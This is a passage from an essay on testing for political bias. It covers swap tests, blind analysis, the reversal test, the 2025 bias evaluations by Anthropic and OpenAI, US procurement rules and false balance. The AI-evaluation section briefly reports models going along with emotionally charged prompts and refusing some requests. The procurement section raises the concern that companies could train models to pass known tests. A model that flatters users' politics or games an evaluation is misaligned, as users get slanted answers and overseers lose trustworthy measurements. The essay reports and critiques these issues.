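Another way is to invent data with a known correct reading and present it as evidence on a contested question. In 2013, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans the same table of figures, described to some as a trial of a skin cream and to others as the effect of banning concealed handguns. People misread the handgun figures more often when the correct reading went against their politics. An editor can find this kind of error without knowing whether handgun bans work.

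Neither method helps with a question purely about values, such as whether the right to own a gun outweighs some number of deaths. For such a question, a tester can only check whether the checklist treats both answers alike and whether people on both sides would accept it.

### Hiding the results from the analyst

Testers' own opinions can influence the result through many small decisions about scoring. Suppose that six of the 29 new A verdicts were hedged with a phrase such as "on balance, probably". If the editor counts them as no verdict, the split becomes 23 to 11 and the p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.058, just above the usual cut-off. Either decision is defensible if the editor makes it before seeing which one gives the more welcome result.

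Researchers tend to look hard for mistakes when a result surprises them and to stop looking when it suits them. Physicists have a remedy, which the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended to other scientists in *Blind analysis* (2015). Someone disguises the data, for example by shuffling the labels or adding an unknown number to every value. The researchers make all their decisions and correct their mistakes before removing the disguise, then report what they find.

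For the checklist, a colleague could rename the sides X and Y at random and keep the key. The editor would then decide how to handle hedged answers, refusals and duplicates before learning which side is which. This doesn't help if the questions were slanted. It also works badly for anyone who has to read the answers, since a paragraph about gun control usually makes its side obvious. These readers can still judge answers without knowing which ones came from the checklist, if someone first removes any headings that would reveal it.

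### Reversing a proposal

Some mirrored questions compare a change with the present situation rather than one camp with another. Bostrom and Ord developed a method for these in *The Reversal Test* (2006), while discussing whether raising human intelligence would be good for the world. They suspected that many objections came from status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

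Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers that works much like a swap test. Some customers had reliable service and others had cheaper service with more power cuts. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred their own service and 5.7% preferred the other group's. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred their own and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. The groups may have had somewhat different needs, but Bostrom and Ord point to many other experiments with similar results.

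Under the reversal test, people who think that raising intelligence would have bad consequences should also consider lowering it. If they think that would be bad too, it is up to them to justify both conclusions, according to the EA Forum's page on the test. Very few of a quantity's possible values can be better than all the values near them, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them, according to a passage quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Reversal test*.

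An editor can use the same idea to test a checklist. Suppose a town has a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, and the checklist leads people to reject the case for either 20 or 40. This suggests that the checklist favours whatever limit already exists. If the limit had been 20, people using the checklist might have rejected 30.

The main objection is that the present value may not be a coincidence. The town may have tried other limits, and it may have built its crossings and junctions to suit this one. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify keeping things as they are. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that they overlooked one such justification, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. One reason is that it needs a quantity that can go up or down, and many proposals don't involve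 one. When a checklist leads people to reject both an increase and a decrease, the editor has a good reason to examine the checklist's default but hasn't yet found an error.

### How AI companies measure even-handedness

In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of political bias that resembles the swap test. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposite political sides. One might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy, and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether both answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. The other two are how often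 a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model, and refused 5% of requests. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it published the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. It also tried other graders, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgements. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Agreement between models doesn't prove accuracy, because they may share a bias. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated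 a pair of answers even-handed although one of them, while polite and neutral, hadn't done what the user wanted.

The comparison between companies is less exact than the table suggests. Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without any. Anthropic notes that such instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness, and Claude's instructions told it to behave in the ways the test rewards.

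An even-handedness score also doesn't show which party the uneven pairs favour. A score of 95% leaves roughly 68 uneven pairs out of 1,350. The score would be the same whether half of them favoured each party, making the model slightly inconsistent, or all 68 favoured the same party, giving it a small but very reliable slant. Publishing the number that favoured each party would let readers run a sign test.

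OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts. Each of 100 topics has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in either direction. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (unbiased) to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
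- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so a small positive score doesn't necessarily mean bias.

Charged prompts caused more bias than calm ones, and charged liberal prompts caused the most. The models may have been more likely to go along with angry liberals than with angry conservatives, or the liberal prompts may have been more strongly worded. A swap test requires the two versions to match in everything but their politics, and nobody has a scale for checking whether "racist border militarization" is as charged as "our country is being invaded".

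OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Both tests measure whether a model treats different users and viewpoints the same way, but neither compares the model's conclusions with known answers. They also cover only single replies and could miss the uneven criticism that Pradhan and colleagues found when users just wanted help thinking something through.

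### What the US government requires

Since the end of 2025, American agencies have had to address political neutrality when they buy language models. The requirement comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025. Under its first principle, "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Under its second, "ideological neutrality", they shouldn't slant answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

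The order itself does badly on a swap test. It names DEI as a dogma, lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among its concepts, and names no dogma from the political right. A defender could reply that the known errors ran in one direction. One of the order's three anecdotes, about an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, does describe a real mistake. But all three were chosen to illustrate one kind of error, so they can't show which way models err in general.

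The detailed instructions are more even. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo from the White House budget office, repeats the two principles without mentioning DEI. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask sellers for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, such as a model card
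- guidance for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

An agency may also ask for more, including the model's standing instructions and the results of the seller's own bias tests. Vought gives paired prompts as an example of such a test. The memo doesn't require a test or set a pass mark. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

In practice, agencies judge compliance largely from documents the seller provides. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that companies in effect assess their own compliance, and that agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation had joined a coalition arguing that Grok broke the neutrality rule, and the government kept using Grok. Hickok campaigns on the issue, but the criticism of self-assessment is fair, because a company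 that chooses its own questions, grader and scoring can pass without doing anything dishonest.

Agencies have since taken different approaches. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause that goes further than the White House memo. It requires sellers to test for bias, with paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible, and to check each year that the system still complies. The department can withhold payment if they don't fix a problem in time. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon told its buyers in October 2026 that compliance was mandatory and gave them template wording to adapt.

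The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has moved away from the language of neutrality in its AI purchasing policy. In the summer, the privacy group EPIC and its allies warned that the agency's draft did not define neutrality and could make models less accurate. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the October version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factually. But the government may run its own automated tests for bias, untruthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time.

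Government testing partly addresses Hickok's objection. An earlier GSA draft would have let officials test models without revealing their methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). Keeping the questions secret prevents companies from training their models to pass, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether the test treats both parties alike, which matters when the officials running it answer to one of them.

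### Equal treatment of unequal cases

EPIC's worry about accuracy is a version of an old complaint about journalism, that treating unequal cases equally is itself a bias. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to it and the view that natural changes could explain it all. The scientific evidence for the two views was far from equal, so these articles gave readers a false picture, a problem known as false balance.

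The objection holds for procedures that give both sides the same result. Suppose the evidence makes each of many claims 90% likely, and a model assigns each one 50%. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, worse than the 0.09 for a model that assigns 90%. Swapping the sides wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would still assign 50%.

Symmetry doesn't require equal results, however, only the same rule for both sides. A tester can check this with invented cases in which the strength of the evidence is known, starting from even odds:

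| Evidence for A against B | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | Even | 1 to 3 | 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound procedure: probability of A | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| False balance | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Steering towards A | 95% | 86% | 67% | 40% | 18% |

False balance keeps the answers close to 50% however strong the evidence is. If a procedure steers, for example by doubling the odds of A every time, its answers respond to the evidence but are always too favourable to A. A swap test detects only steering, which makes the probabilities of A in two mirrored cases add up to more than 100%. In this example, they could be 95% and 18%, which add up to 113%.

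On real questions, somebody has to judge how much stronger one side's case is than the other's. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there are several legitimate views, and Anthropic wants Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. These exceptions are sensible, but the people who apply them can favour a side when they decide which questions are settled. The White House has a version of the same problem, because neither the executive order nor the budget office's memo covers what a model should do when a true answer pleases one party. A tester can at least write down which questions count as settled, and why, before running any of them, and ask people from both camps to review the list.
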